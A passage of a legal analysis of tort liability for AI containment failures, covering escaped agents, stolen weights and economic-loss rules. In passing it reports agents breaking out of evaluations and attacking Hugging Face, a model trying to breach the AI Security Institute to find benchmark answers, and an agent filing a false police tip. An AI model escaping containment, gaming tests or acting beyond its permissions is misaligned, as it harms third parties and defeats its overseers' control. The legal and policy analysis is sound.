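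A UK Human Rights Blog post argues that English judges could develop a modified *Rylands* rule for escaped AI, partly because a claimant may be unable to prove what went wrong inside an opaque model. It adds that they probably won't, since most of the reported incidents could support a negligence claim. Australia's High Court, by contrast, abolished *Rylands* as a separate rule in *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones* (1994) and absorbed it into negligence.

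### The American test for abnormally dangerous activities

Most American states accept some form of strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, and claimants there do not need an interest in land. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977) lists six factors for deciding which activities qualify. The judge weighs them together, and none is required. The table applies the factors to a laboratory that stores dangerous model weights and to one that runs a capable agent without safeguards.

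| Factor | Storing dangerous weights | Running a capable agent without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of harm to people, land or belongings | Fairly low in any one year, and someone must misuse the copy | Higher, because the agent can act by itself and several companies reported escapes in 2026 |
| Harm likely to be great | Yes, if the model enables attacks that public models cannot | Possibly, if it reached a hospital or power company; known losses are mostly staff time and exposed data |
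| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | True of a determined state, less so of ordinary thieves | True of software barriers, much less so of a disconnected network |
| Activity is not common | Storing weights is common, but few organisations hold weights this dangerous | Few organisations do it |
| Place is unsuitable | The building hardly matters; an internet-connected server is worse than an offline one | An internet-connected network is the nearest equivalent to blasting in a city |
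| Danger outweighs value to the community | Often doubtful, since research and products depend on the weights | Depends on whether an isolated test would have been as informative |

The case for strict liability is stronger for the agent than for the weights, because weights do nothing until somebody runs them, and a laboratory can lock them away without making them useless. But stored explosives do nothing by themselves either, and in *Yukon Equipment*, where thieves had set off the explosion, Alaska's Supreme Court declined to apply the six factors and adopted a flat rule that whoever stores explosives pays for the damage. A court that took the same view of the most dangerous weights would make a laboratory liable for harm done with stolen weights, even if its security was excellent. Other courts may hesitate, because the *Restatement* extends strict liability to harm triggered by careless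 or reckless strangers but does not mention deliberate criminals.

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* reduces the test to two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues for applying the doctrine to advanced AI but concedes that courts have traditionally used it for injuries and property damage, not financial loss or data theft. He expects that courts could extend it, especially where a cyberattack has physical effects. The owner of a cold store whose medicines spoiled would therefore have a much better claim than Hugging Face, even if the same agent had attacked both.

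### When care would have prevented the accident

The most influential argument against extending strict liability is Judge Richard Posner's opinion in *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990). In January 1979 a railway tank car holding 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a flammable and toxic chemical, began leaking in a yard near Chicago, and the authorities evacuated nearby homes. Indiana Harbor Belt, the railroad that ran the yard, had to pay about $981,000 for the clean-up and sued American Cyanamid, which had made and shipped the chemical. A trial court held Cyanamid strictly liable, but Posner's court reversed that decision and sent the negligence claim back for trial.

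Posner treated negligence as the normal rule, which works well if reasonable care can prevent the accident. Strict liability is useful when care cannot, because it gives the defendant a reason to move the activity, change it or do less of it. The acrylonitrile leaked from an outlet with a broken lid, not because it had corroded the tank, so somebody had probably failed to maintain or inspect the car. Posner thought proper care would have made the danger of a spill negligible. Rerouting the shipments was not promising either, since routes around the big cities were longer and might have caused more accidents.

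He added that abnormal danger is a property of activities, not substances. The court had to decide whether carrying acrylonitrile by rail through a city was abnormally dangerous, however dangerous the chemical itself may be. Similarly, a claimant against a laboratory would have to show that the way it stored the weights or ran the test was abnormally dangerous, which is harder than showing that the model could cause great harm.

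Several of the 2026 escapes look like failures of ordinary care. Anthropic attributed its breaches to misconfigured evaluations, which careful staff could have configured properly. OpenAI restarted its tests two days after taking a compromised system offline. Porcaro, citing Reuters, says OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. He treats this delay as evidence that advanced AI is ultrahazardous, but it is at least as strong evidence of poor monitoring, which negligence law already covers.

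The comparison with acrylonitrile is imperfect because an agent that can find unknown software flaws may, unlike a chemical, search its test environment for them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in July 2026 that a model had tried to breach the institute's infrastructure to find answers to an impossible benchmark. This was only an attempt, but it shows that such behaviour is not confined to one company's tests. A barrier that was adequate for last year's model may also fail against this year's even if nobody was careless.

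A laboratory could avoid most of this risk by running the agent on machines with no path to the internet. If isolation costs less than the harm it prevents, a court should treat a failure to isolate the agent as negligence, and Posner's argument holds. But some tests need live websites or outside services, and isolation would make them worthless. A careful laboratory running those tests would still expose other people to some risk, as in the earlier example of the $8 million measure, and only strict liability would make it consider that risk when choosing its activity level.

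A similar argument applies to stolen weights. If leading laboratories cannot reliably keep out a determined intelligence service, better security will not remove the risk, but keeping fewer copies would reduce it. For example, a laboratory could delete a model it trained to misbehave once the study ends. A court in a negligence case would probably examine how well the laboratory guarded the file and might never consider whether the laboratory needed to keep it.

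Posner also distinguished *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972), in which a trailer full of petrol broke away from its truck and spilled onto a road, and a motorist died when the petrol exploded. Washington's Supreme Court imposed strict liability partly because such an explosion tends to destroy the evidence of what went wrong. Posner saw no such problem with the tank car, which survived the leak. An escape from a well-monitored test is like the tank car leak, since the logs survive. If the laboratory never recorded what its agents did, or an agent deleted the records, *Siegler* is the better precedent.

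### The case for making careful laboratories pay

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil objects to rules that excuse a developer for following best practice. Anthropic had told California legislators that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety protocol fell short of best practices or relevant standards and the shortfall contributed materially to the catastrophe. Weil replies that AI safety is an unsolved technical problem, as Anthropic acknowledged, so the best known methods may not be good enough and the responsible decision may be to wait for better ones.

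If the industry's best sandbox has a one-in-fifty chance of failing against a new model, laboratories that use it are still following best practice, so negligence law gives them little reason to postpone the test. Strict liability gives them more reason to wait, and it leaves the decision to the people who know most about the model. Weil prefers this to having regulators write detailed rules.

Porcaro emphasises that, under strict liability, jurors would not have to decipher cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care required. He suggests that the company hosting a model and the person using it might be jointly liable for the harm. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents establish who pays for damage by rogue agents or how careful companies must be. Under strict liability, courts would not need to decide how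 careful companies must be, but a laboratory, its tester and their cloud provider could still argue for years about who was carrying on the dangerous activity.

The law on animals may be a better model than the law on dynamite. The keeper of a tiger is strictly liable from the start, but a dog's owner generally becomes strictly liable only once they know, or have reason to know, that the dog is unusually dangerous. Under a similar rule for AI, a laboratory would be liable for an ordinary agent only if it was negligent, but strictly liable for a particular model once it knew or had reason to know that the model tended to break out of tests. OpenAI would have met that condition when it restarted its evaluations in July. Because a laboratory could delay strict liability by not testing, "reason to know" would have to include what it would have learned from tests it should have run.

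Such a rule would also apply beyond the most powerful models. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, reports that the Anthropic agent that sent police a false tip had also tried to fill in State Department visa applications. Anthropic described it as a "non-frontier research agent" and seems to have found the incidents only months later, while searching old logs. A strict liability rule limited to frontier models might not have covered this agent.

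Weil acknowledges that liability deters governments less than companies, because officials respond more to political incentives and sovereign immunity often protects the state. In *Laird v. Nelms* (1972), a case about damage from a military sonic boom, the US Supreme Court held, for example, that Congress had not allowed people to sue the federal government for ultrahazardous activities without proof of fault. A victim might therefore recover damages from a careful company but not from an equally careful federal agency that ran the same test.

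### The case against

The sixth *Restatement* factor supports Calo's doubt that courts would impose strict liability on AI makers, since almost any laboratory can point to research benefits. But the general usefulness of AI should not decide the question, because blasting is also useful and builders still pay for the damage it causes. A judge ought to consider what the particular test contributed and whether the laboratory could have obtained the same results more safely.

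Strict liability may also add less than its supporters expect. The law professor Anat Lior tells Axios that courts need not always examine how an AI system works internally to find fault. A court may infer fault simply from the fact that a self-driving car ran a red light. English judges reasoned this way in *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), where a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by. Barrels don't normally fall out of warehouses unless someone was careless. If judges accept the same inference about agents that break out of test networks, victims get much of the practical benefit of strict liability, while a laboratory can still defend itself by proving it was careful. The inference is weaker for new models, though, because nobody has enough experience to say that they rarely escape from careful laboratories.

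#### Open models and small developers

Kahn lists possible harm to open-source AI among the drawbacks of strict liability. Someone who publishes weights for free earns little from them and cannot monitor users or withdraw the model after an accident. A large company can spread the cost of liability over millions of customers, but a university group cannot. Kahn also says strict liability might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that must pay for any harm its customers cause with an agent may prefer to offer the service itself.

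These objections have less force against a rule limited to containment failures. A developer that deliberately publishes a model has no further duty to contain it, so the rule would not affect ordinary open releases. A small developer with a harmless model could expect to pay little in damages. Small size is a poor reason to exempt a developer whose model is dangerous, since that developer poses much the same risk as a large company and has less money to compensate victims.

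Limiting strict liability to leaks creates a perverse incentive to publish. If a laboratory were liable only for negligence when it published a model, it could avoid strict liability for a leak by making the weights available to everyone. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover dangerous publication too, and the concern about open models would return.

Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, rejects special treatment for open developers. He compares it to charitable immunity, the discredited doctrine that once protected charities from negligence suits. Donating code or a model may be generous and very useful, he argues, but it does not displace the ordinary reasons for requiring due care. This is a good argument against a complete exemption, but it does not establish that open developers should be liable even when they have taken due care.

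#### Contract instead of tort

Dean Ball prefers to handle liability through contracts. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he proposes that AI systems negotiate agreements between developers and business customers, with terms that depend on the risk. A developer might promise a florist generous reimbursement and a hospital less. The agreements could also provide compensation for outsiders in exchange for protecting the developer from tort claims. Ball thinks this would be more predictable than American litigation, in which a few claimants win enormous sums.

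A reader replied that the main dispute is between an AI developer at fault and an injured stranger who has no contract with it. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, Weil is likewise more concerned with harm to third parties than with how companies serve their own customers. This objection is decisive for most containment failures. The owners of the 15 computers that ran Anthropic's malicious package had no chance to negotiate with Anthropic. Two companies can agree to compensate a stranger, but they cannot sign away the stranger's right to sue. Only legislation could do that, and the stranger might reasonably oppose it.

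Contracts could still allocate losses among a laboratory, its outside testers and its cloud provider, because these parties do negotiate with one another. Ball says his system probably would not, on its own, cover catastrophic risks such as an accidental pandemic caused by AI-assisted drug research. For such risks he considers technical standards or collective insurance.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

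Legislators can create strict liability without waiting for a court to call AI abnormally dangerous. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products marketed or put into service after 9 December 2026, does this for software and AI as well as physical goods. The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. The UK Human Rights Blog calls this "qualified strict liability" because deciding whether a product is defective involves some of the same considerations as negligence. A developer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict that defence.

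The directive is a poor remedy for containment failures because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. In *Veedfald* (2001), the EU's Court of Justice said that the equivalent exemption in the old directive mainly covers cases where someone other than the producer takes the product out of production. Stolen or leaked research weights fit that description closely. The directive probably doesn't cover a file of answers about pathogens at all, since under its recitals information is not a product.

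A running agent is a harder case, because a product can be put into service without being sold. "Putting into service" means the product's first use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. In *Veedfald*, the defendant was responsible for a hospital that had made a fluid for preserving kidneys and used it in a transplant, and the court refused to apply the exemption even though the defendant had not sold anything. A company in Paris that uses its own unreleased agent for everyday programming has arguably put it into service. An evaluation of the agent's safety looks more like unfinished production. If the evaluation runs on American servers, it probably isn't a first use in the EU, even if the agent attacks a computer in Paris.

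A claimant would have a stronger case if the escaped model was already on sale. UK Human Rights Blog says one of the two OpenAI models involved in the Hugging Face break-in had been released. The developer could respond that the tested version had its safeguards disabled and was not the product customers received.

Even if a court accepted that an escaped agent was a product, only natural persons could claim compensation under the directive. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that the owner does not use exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of non-professional data. The cold store would therefore recover nothing. Patients whose health records an agent copied would generally have no claim for the exposure alone, because copying does not destroy or corrupt the records.

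The separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have helped a wider group of claimants, including businesses. It would have made evidence about high-risk AI systems easier to obtain and, in some cases, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. Claimants would still have had to establish fault, so it was not a strict liability law.

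### The CLAIM Act and other American bills

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October 2026. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, describes its purpose as helping people harmed by AI systems sue developers for damages. Giving third parties a right to sue would answer the main objection to relying on contract.

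The effect of such a law on containment would depend on whether developers could defend themselves by proving reasonable care. Without that defence, they would be strictly liable to strangers. If the defence were available, the law would mainly confirm that developers owe strangers a duty of care, which many victims can already argue in state courts. The effect would depend just as much on which losses the law covered. A claim limited to injury and property damage would leave Hugging Face in roughly its current position.

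A discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would cover more kinds of loss. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) explains that developers would face negligence, strict liability and warranty claims for harm that includes financial loss and damage to reputation. Courts could not enforce contract terms that unreasonably limit liability. The draft would remove the difficulty that Porcaro identifies with the common-law doctrine.

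The draft nevertheless moves AI law towards product liability. So does the earlier AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025 and which would classify AI systems as products. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), from Hawley's office, reports that he explained the bill with the example of a defective toy car that injures a child. The example suits a faulty chatbot much better than a research model that nobody outside the laboratory was supposed to use. A product law would need to cover storage and internal testing expressly to deal with containment.

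None of these proposals had become law by mid-November 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reported in October that Congress had not yet passed a federal AI law and was out of session until after the midterm elections. Tort is mostly state law, so Porcaro thinks state legislatures could act first by declaring advanced AI ultrahazardous. They could also specify whether the rule covers stolen data and the cost of investigating a break-in, which courts would otherwise have to settle case by case.

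## Which downstream parties can recover their losses

A victim who doesn't have to prove negligence must still show a loss that the law compensates, and courts rarely award damages for pure economic loss. In 1969 contractors digging up a road in Birmingham cut the cable that supplied a steel factory with electricity. The company had to empty a furnace early, which reduced the value of the metal in it by £368 and cost the company £400 in profit on that batch. It also lost £1,767 in profit on four more batches that it could have made before the power came back. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), the English Court of Appeal awarded the £368 for the damaged metal and the £400 in profit lost because of that damage. It refused the £1,767 as pure economic loss, because the power cut had only stopped the company from making the later batches.

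Most downstream parties suffer only losses like the £1,767, just as the clinics in the earlier example lost only income when the cold store's medicines spoiled.

### Two outbreaks near one laboratory site

Courts have twice applied this rule to the research site at Pirbright in Surrey, where scientists study foot-and-mouth disease. The disease spreads so easily among cattle, pigs and sheep that governments kill exposed animals and stop farmers from moving the rest.

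Cattle near Pirbright caught foot-and-mouth disease in late 1959 or early 1960, allegedly from a virus that the research institute there had imported from Africa. *Foot & Mouth outbreak in Surrey 50 years ago set legal precedent*, by the solicitor Alan Bannister, reports that the Ministry of Agriculture closed the markets at Guildford and Farnham, and that the auctioneers who sold cattle there sued the institute for their lost profits. The auctioneers lost in *Weller v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute* (1965). Justice Widgery held that the institute owed a duty of care to cattle owners, because the virus could infect their animals, but not to the auctioneers, who had no cattle at risk.

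In August 2007 the disease appeared on a farm about three miles from the same site, where two organisations were by then working with live virus. The Institute for Animal Health, which was mostly publicly funded, used small amounts for research, while a private company, Merial, grew it in 6,000-litre batches to make vaccine. *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus* (Spratt, 2007) found very little doubt that the virus came from one of them, since both had been using a strain not believed to be circulating in nature.

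The virus most likely escaped through a drain. Merial treated its waste with citric acid, but its site director accepted that some live virus probably survived. Spratt estimated that even a treatment that killed 99.99% of the virus would have left about a billion infectious units from the two batches grown that July. The waste then ran through old pipes to a final treatment plant, which the Institute managed. The pipes were therefore part of the containment system, but a survey after the outbreak found corrosion, misaligned joints and tree roots in them. The Health and Safety Executive (2007), Britain's workplace safety regulator, judged it likely that live virus had leaked into the soil. Contractors' lorries had been driving over the ground above the pipes and may have carried the virus to the farm.

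#### Who was to pay for the drains

The people responsible for the site had known for years that the pipes needed replacing. Spratt found letters about this dating back to 2003 between the Institute, Merial, Defra (the government department that licensed both laboratories) and the research council that owned the site. Progress was slow because of concerns about cost, disagreement over how much of the pipe was Merial's responsibility, and plans to redevelop the site.

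Spratt concluded that the money had not been made available. Hilary Benn, the minister in charge of Defra, disputed that a shortage of funds was to blame. In the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *Minutes of Evidence* (2007), he pointed out that £31 million had gone into the site and that nobody had proposed spending any of it on the drains. He also conceded that nobody had looked down them, and that Merial and the Institute were still discussing who would pay. The two accounts are compatible, because Pirbright had money but no organisation expected to gain enough from a new drain to pay for it.

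The regulator did little to change that. Sir Bill Callaghan, who reviewed the licensing system after the outbreak, found that Defra assigned less than half of one official's time to all the laboratories that handled the most dangerous animal viruses. He also found that the local authorities responsible for enforcement had never used their powers (Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Committee, *Sixth Report*). The maximum penalty for breaching a licence was £5,000, according to *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007* (Anderson, 2008), the official review of the government's response to the outbreak.

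The disease reached eight farms and led to the slaughter of 2,160 animals. Anderson reports Defra's estimates that the outbreak cost the department £47 million and the livestock industry £100 million. Even at a generous £1,000 each, the slaughtered animals would have been worth only about £2.2 million. Most of the industry's loss came from bans on exports and on moving livestock, which affected farmers throughout Great Britain.

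#### Why the farmers' claims failed

Under the Animal Health Act 1981, the government had to pay owners the value of the animals it slaughtered, whoever was at fault. Farmers who could not move their healthy animals had no such right. In October 2007 the government announced £12.5 million in support for farmers in England, but that was a political decision, and the sum was small compared with the industry's loss.

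Fourteen farmers sued the Institute, Merial and Defra. The legal news site Mondaq reports that seven had lost animals in the cull and quickly settled. The other seven owned animals that had never been infected or exposed. They claimed for lost milk production, poor sale prices, disrupted breeding and the cost of feeding animals they could not sell. In March 2009 Justice Tugendhat dismissed their claims without a trial, even while assuming that the defendants' negligence had caused the outbreak.

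The fullest summary of the judge's reasoning is Old Square Chambers' *D Pride & Partners (a firm) & ors v. Institute for Animal Health* (2009). Barristers from these chambers represented the Institute, which helps explain why they welcome the ruling. The judge accepted that some of the losses might count as physical damage. A pig that grows too fat because its owner can't send it to slaughter has arguably suffered harm, much like fruit that rots during a delay.

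But the judge held that even this damage was too indirect, because the government's restrictions had caused it, not infection. If these seven farmers could recover, he saw no principled reason to refuse every other livestock farmer in Great Britain, or the hauliers, slaughterhouses and auctioneers. The same limit applied to the claims in nuisance and under *Rylands v Fletcher*.

In practice, a farmer next to an infected farm might lose his herd and receive its full value, while a Scottish sheep farmer who couldn't bring his animals to the autumn sales bore the loss himself. The restrictions that kept him from the sales were a predictable response to the kind of escape that the drains were supposed to prevent.

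### Are unlimited claims a real danger?

Courts refuse these claims mainly because they fear that liability would have no clear limit. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo gave the classic warning in 1931 against liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Widgery listed others who might sue if the auctioneers won, including transport contractors with no animals to carry, dairymen short of milk and sellers of cattle feed. He added that the size of the consequences could not by itself deprive the auctioneers of their rights.

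The fear of open-ended liability is reasonable, but it applies to physical damage too. A company that carelessly burns down a city owes damages to everyone whose house it destroys, however many there are. Economic loss differs because it passes from one business to the next through contracts and customers, so it is hard to say where it ends. That difficulty is a reason to look for a workable boundary, and several courts have found one without requiring physical damage.

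#### Potatoes and an airport

In *Perre v Apand Pty Ltd* (1999), Apand had supplied infected seed potatoes to a farm in South Australia. The disease did not spread to the Perre family's land nearby. But for five years after an outbreak, Western Australia refused potatoes grown within 20 kilometres of it, and the Perres had made their most profitable sales there. Australia's High Court allowed their claim, although their loss was purely economic.

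The judges gave separate reasons, but an important one was the Perres' vulnerability, since they could do nothing to protect themselves and the supplier knew or should have known this. The 20-kilometre rule also made the affected growers identifiable in advance. Tugendhat's objection in 2009 was that Britain's restrictions covered the whole country. A narrower ban might have produced a stronger claim. This is a little perverse, because a careless party can owe less when the harm is more widespread.

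New Jersey's Supreme Court drew a similar boundary in *People Express Airlines v. Consolidated Rail* (1985). A flammable chemical escaped from a railway tank car near Newark Airport and caught fire, and the authorities evacuated everyone within a mile. People Express lost the use of its terminal for about twelve hours. Its property was undamaged, but it had to cancel flights and could not answer booking calls. The court let the airline sue because the railway had reason to know that this business was next door and would lose money in an evacuation. Under the court's test, a defendant owes a duty to an identifiable class of claimants if it could foresee who they were, roughly how many, and what sort of loss they would suffer, which would exclude a driver stuck in traffic outside the airport.

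Few American states have followed New Jersey. New York's highest court, for example, rejected a delicatessen's claim in 2001 after part of an office tower's wall collapsed and the city closed the surrounding streets.

#### Rice from a field trial

Among successful claims, the closest parallel to a containment failure in AI research involved an experimental crop. In August 2006 the US government announced that traces of an unapproved genetically modified rice had turned up in the commercial long-grain supply. Bayer owned the variety, and field trials of it had ended in 2001. Government investigators never established how it got into the commercial supply. Japan stopped buying American long-grain rice, the European Union demanded tests, and the price fell.

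Farmers alleged that Bayer and its research partners had carelessly handled field trials of experimental rice, allowing it to mix with the commercial crop. They said the resulting loss of export markets reduced the price every grower could charge. A federal judge in Missouri let the negligence claims go to trial despite Bayer's objection that the losses were purely economic. The first jury awarded two farmers about $2 million in 2009. In 2011 Bayer agreed to pay up to $750 million to settle with about 11,000 farmers, with payments based largely on how much rice each had planted.

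A settlement does not set a legal precedent, and these claims had a physical element that the British farmers' claims lacked. Still, most of the money compensated for a fall in prices, which is clearly an economic loss. The case also weakens the argument that courts can't handle claims of this size. Eleven thousand people claimed from one defendant over one escape, and acreage was a simple basis for dividing the money.

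#### Arguments for the rule besides the number of claims

The law professor William Bishop argued in 1982 that some economic losses are not losses to society. If a market closes for a month, its auctioneers may lose sales to auctioneers in the next county, who gain about as much as the first group loses. A defendant that had to pay for every lost sale would then pay for more harm than it had caused, and might spend too much on precautions. His argument is a better reason for caution than the number of claimants, but it doesn't justify refusing every claim. A sheep farmer who pays for a month's extra feed has used up real resources, and nobody else gains an equivalent benefit from the delay.

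A second argument is that businesses can insure themselves against interruptions more cheaply than courts can decide thousands of claims. That may be true of a factory that loses power, but in 2007, as Anderson notes, insurance against losses from animal disease was not widespread among farmers.

### California's rule

OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so California's rule is especially important for AI. The state's Supreme Court settled it in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). A well at Aliso Canyon, near Los Angeles, leaked natural gas for almost four months from October 2015, and thousands of families temporarily moved away. Local businesses that lost customers sued the gas company and proposed limiting the claim to businesses within five miles.

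The court unanimously rejected the five-mile limit because it would include one shop and exclude another a few streets further on that had lost just as much, and the judges could find no principled boundary. Californian businesses can recover pure economic loss only in special situations. The main example is *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), where a contractor was late renovating a restaurant inside an airport. The restaurant had no contract with the contractor, but could sue because the work was for its benefit.

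This exception is unlikely to help someone harmed by an escaped agent, because a laboratory does not run a security evaluation for the benefit of a company that its agents later attack. The exception might help a platform that had agreed to host part of the test.

A victim outside California may be able to argue that another state's law should apply, usually the law of the place where the harm occurred. An airline in Newark and a software company in Los Angeles could therefore suffer the same loss from the same escape, but only the airline would have a realistic claim.

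### Who could recover after an agent escapes

The organisation whose computers the agent enters has the strongest claim. Whether it can recover in negligence may depend on whether a court regards what happened to its computers as property damage.

#### Corrupted data and servers out of use

If an agent runs a pump until it breaks, the damage is plainly physical. Most intrusions leave the hardware intact, and courts disagree about whether they cause physical damage. Much of the law on this question comes from insurance disputes over the meaning of "physical damage" in a policy, so it is only a guide to negligence cases.

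In *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), a power cut erased programming from a company's computers. A federal judge in Arizona held that physical damage included the loss of access, use and functionality. A California appeals court took a narrower view in *Ward General v. Employers Fire* (2003), after a business lost its database in a computer crash. The court held that losing information is not a physical loss if the machine that stored it is unharmed.

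*Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) is even more relevant to the break-in at Hugging Face. A former employee sent critical emails to thousands of Intel's staff, and Intel sued for trespass to its computers. California's Supreme Court rejected the claim because the emails had not damaged the computers or impaired how they worked. Intel's staff had lost time reading the emails and trying to block them, but the court did not count this as an injury to the computers. Trespass, unlike negligence, is an intentional wrong, but the court's reasoning suggests that wages spent investigating a break-in are not in themselves property damage.

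The victim might reply that malicious code makes a server unfit for use until somebody cleans it. In the English case *The Orjula* (1995), acid leaked onto a ship's deck, and the port authorities would not let the ship sail until it had been decontaminated. The judge was prepared to treat the contamination as damage to the ship. A company that has to shut down and rebuild a server before anyone can trust it is in much the same position. This argument should be strong if the agent altered or controlled the server, but weak if it only copied files from it.

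In *Horizons of pure economic loss*, Mark Wilde (2025) argues that English law's strict distinction between physical and economic harm no longer suits software. He discusses the Post Office scandal, in which faults in Fujitsu's accounting system made it look as if hundreds of branch managers had lost or stolen money. The managers had no contract with Fujitsu, and their losses were largely financial. Wilde thinks Fujitsu could still have owed them a duty, partly because it had designed the system for their use. That argument would not help many victims of an escaped agent, because they usually have no prior relationship with the laboratory.

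Wilde explains that someone without a sufficient legal interest in the damaged property is treated as having suffered a purely financial loss. This can be a further problem for online companies, many of which rent their computing from a cloud provider. If an agent disables the provider's machines, these companies lose business but do not own the damaged property.

#### Users, suspended work and volunteers

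Users of a breached platform may have to replace their passwords and check whether anyone has copied their private files. Unless the agent also damaged the users' own systems, these losses are purely economic. The users usually have a contract with the platform, but such contracts often limit what the platform must pay, and the platform may have done nothing wrong.

Companies that suspend work as a precaution are even less likely to recover their losses. Suppose an agent plants harmful code in a public software registry, and a payroll company stops all updates for a week to check whether it has used any. If it finds the code on its own machines, it can claim as a direct victim. If it finds nothing, it is in the same position as the British farmers whose animals were healthy, even though its precautions may have been sensible and it has probably lost more than some companies that did find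 the code. A government order to stop using the registry would weaken its claim further, because the order would be a separate cause of the loss.

The people who maintain a registry have to remove the harmful code and answer worried users. If their employer owns the servers, it can try to claim that the agent damaged its property. Volunteers mostly lose unpaid time, so even a rule that allowed claims for lost income would do little for them.

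The table compares the likely results in California with those under New Jersey's more generous rule, assuming in both cases that the claimant can prove negligence.

| Claimant | Typical loss | California | New Jersey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breached platform | Cleaning and rebuilding servers | Arguable as property damage | Probably recoverable |
| Breached platform | Investigating copied data | Doubtful | Recoverable if the laboratory had reason to expect an attack on it |
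| Platform's users | New credentials, exposed files | Unlikely | Possible for a small, predictable group |
| Company that suspends work | Lost sales | No | Unlikely unless the laboratory could have identified it beforehand |
| Volunteer maintainers | Unpaid time | No | Little or nothing |

Public authorities may also struggle to recover the cost of responding. When a railway tank car leaked near Flagstaff, Arizona, the city sued the railway for the cost of its emergency services. A federal appeals court ruled in 1983 that taxpayers normally bear such costs unless a statute provides otherwise. An agency would be in a better position if an AI agent had entered its own computers than if it had only helped other victims.

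### How unrecoverable losses weaken containment

The laboratory in the earlier example has a 2% yearly chance of an escape that causes $1 billion in losses. If $300 million of this falls on people with property damage, $700 million falls on everyone else, and courts award only the $300 million, the laboratory's expected damages are $6 million a year. This is less than the $8 million containment measure, so the laboratory will not pay for it, even under a negligence rule.

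Bishop's point about transfers doesn't justify this outcome. Suppose $300 million of the unrecoverable loss is business that moved to competitors, and the real cost to society is $700 million. The measure reduces the yearly chance of an escape by 1.5 percentage points, so it still prevents $10.5 million in expected losses a year. It is worth its cost, but the laboratory has no financial reason to buy it.

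Pirbright shows a similar gap between liability and loss. If the institute's managers had asked a lawyer in 2003 how much a leak could cost them, the correct answer would have excluded most of the £100 million that farmers later lost. Nothing in the official reports suggests that anyone delayed the repairs because of *Weller*, however, and a publicly funded institute may not respond to damages as a company would. Two organisations also shared the pipes, so each could hope that the other would pay for the repair.

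### Ways to make the laboratory pay for more of the loss

#### A wider duty of care

Courts could adopt the New Jersey rule for escapes. Suppose that, in the example, $200 million of the unrecoverable loss fell on businesses that the laboratory could have identified before the test, such as companies whose products ran on a platform its agents were likely to attack. Recoverable losses would rise to $500 million and expected damages to $10 million a year, so the laboratory would take the $8 million measure to avoid being negligent. A wider duty can therefore improve containment without covering every victim. Under strict liability, however, the same change would not be enough to make the laboratory take the measure, which would save it only $7.5 million a year.

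It is hard to decide who is identifiable on the internet. In New Jersey a one-mile circle largely determined who was identifiable, and in *Perre* a 20-kilometre one did. A laboratory might be able to list the services its agents could reach with the passwords and software they had been given, but it could hardly list everyone who used those services. Vulnerability would be a useful second test. A company that could have kept a spare copy of the software it needed has a weaker case than one that had no way to prepare.

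Canada's experience suggests that a more flexible approach may not help many more people. Wilde praises Canadian courts for treating different kinds of economic loss differently. Yet in 2020 Canada's Supreme Court voted five to four to reject a claim by sandwich-shop owners who had lost sales after their meat supplier recalled products because of a listeria outbreak. The majority thought the owners could have protected themselves by contract. A stranger to an AI laboratory could not do this, so the decision would not necessarily defeat a claim over an escaped agent, but it shows how unpredictable a flexible rule can be.

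#### Statutory claims, as for oil spills

Legislators can limit who recovers more openly than judges, who have to justify the limit by principle. Oil spills are the best precedent. Under the general rule of American maritime law, a hotel near a polluted beach could not sue for lost bookings. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 changed this by letting any claimant recover profits lost because a spill harmed property or natural resources, even if the claimant did not own what was harmed, and without having to prove negligence.

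After BP's Deepwater Horizon well blew out in 2010, a claims facility that BP funded paid about $6.2 billion to some 220,000 people and businesses. That is a far larger class than the British farmers and their hauliers, and the payments did not need a trial for each claimant. But they required a lot of administration and led to long disputes about which losses the spill had caused.

The Act also has limits that would matter for AI. When the government suspended deepwater drilling after the blowout, companies that depended on drilling lost work, but a federal court in Louisiana ruled in 2016 that the Act did not cover those losses. Scottish judges also limited recovery after the tanker *Braer* spilled oil off Shetland in 1993 and the authorities closed the surrounding waters to fishing. They ruled that a mainland company that bred young salmon for Shetland's fish farms could not recover its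 lost sales under the oil-pollution statutes, because its loss was too indirect.

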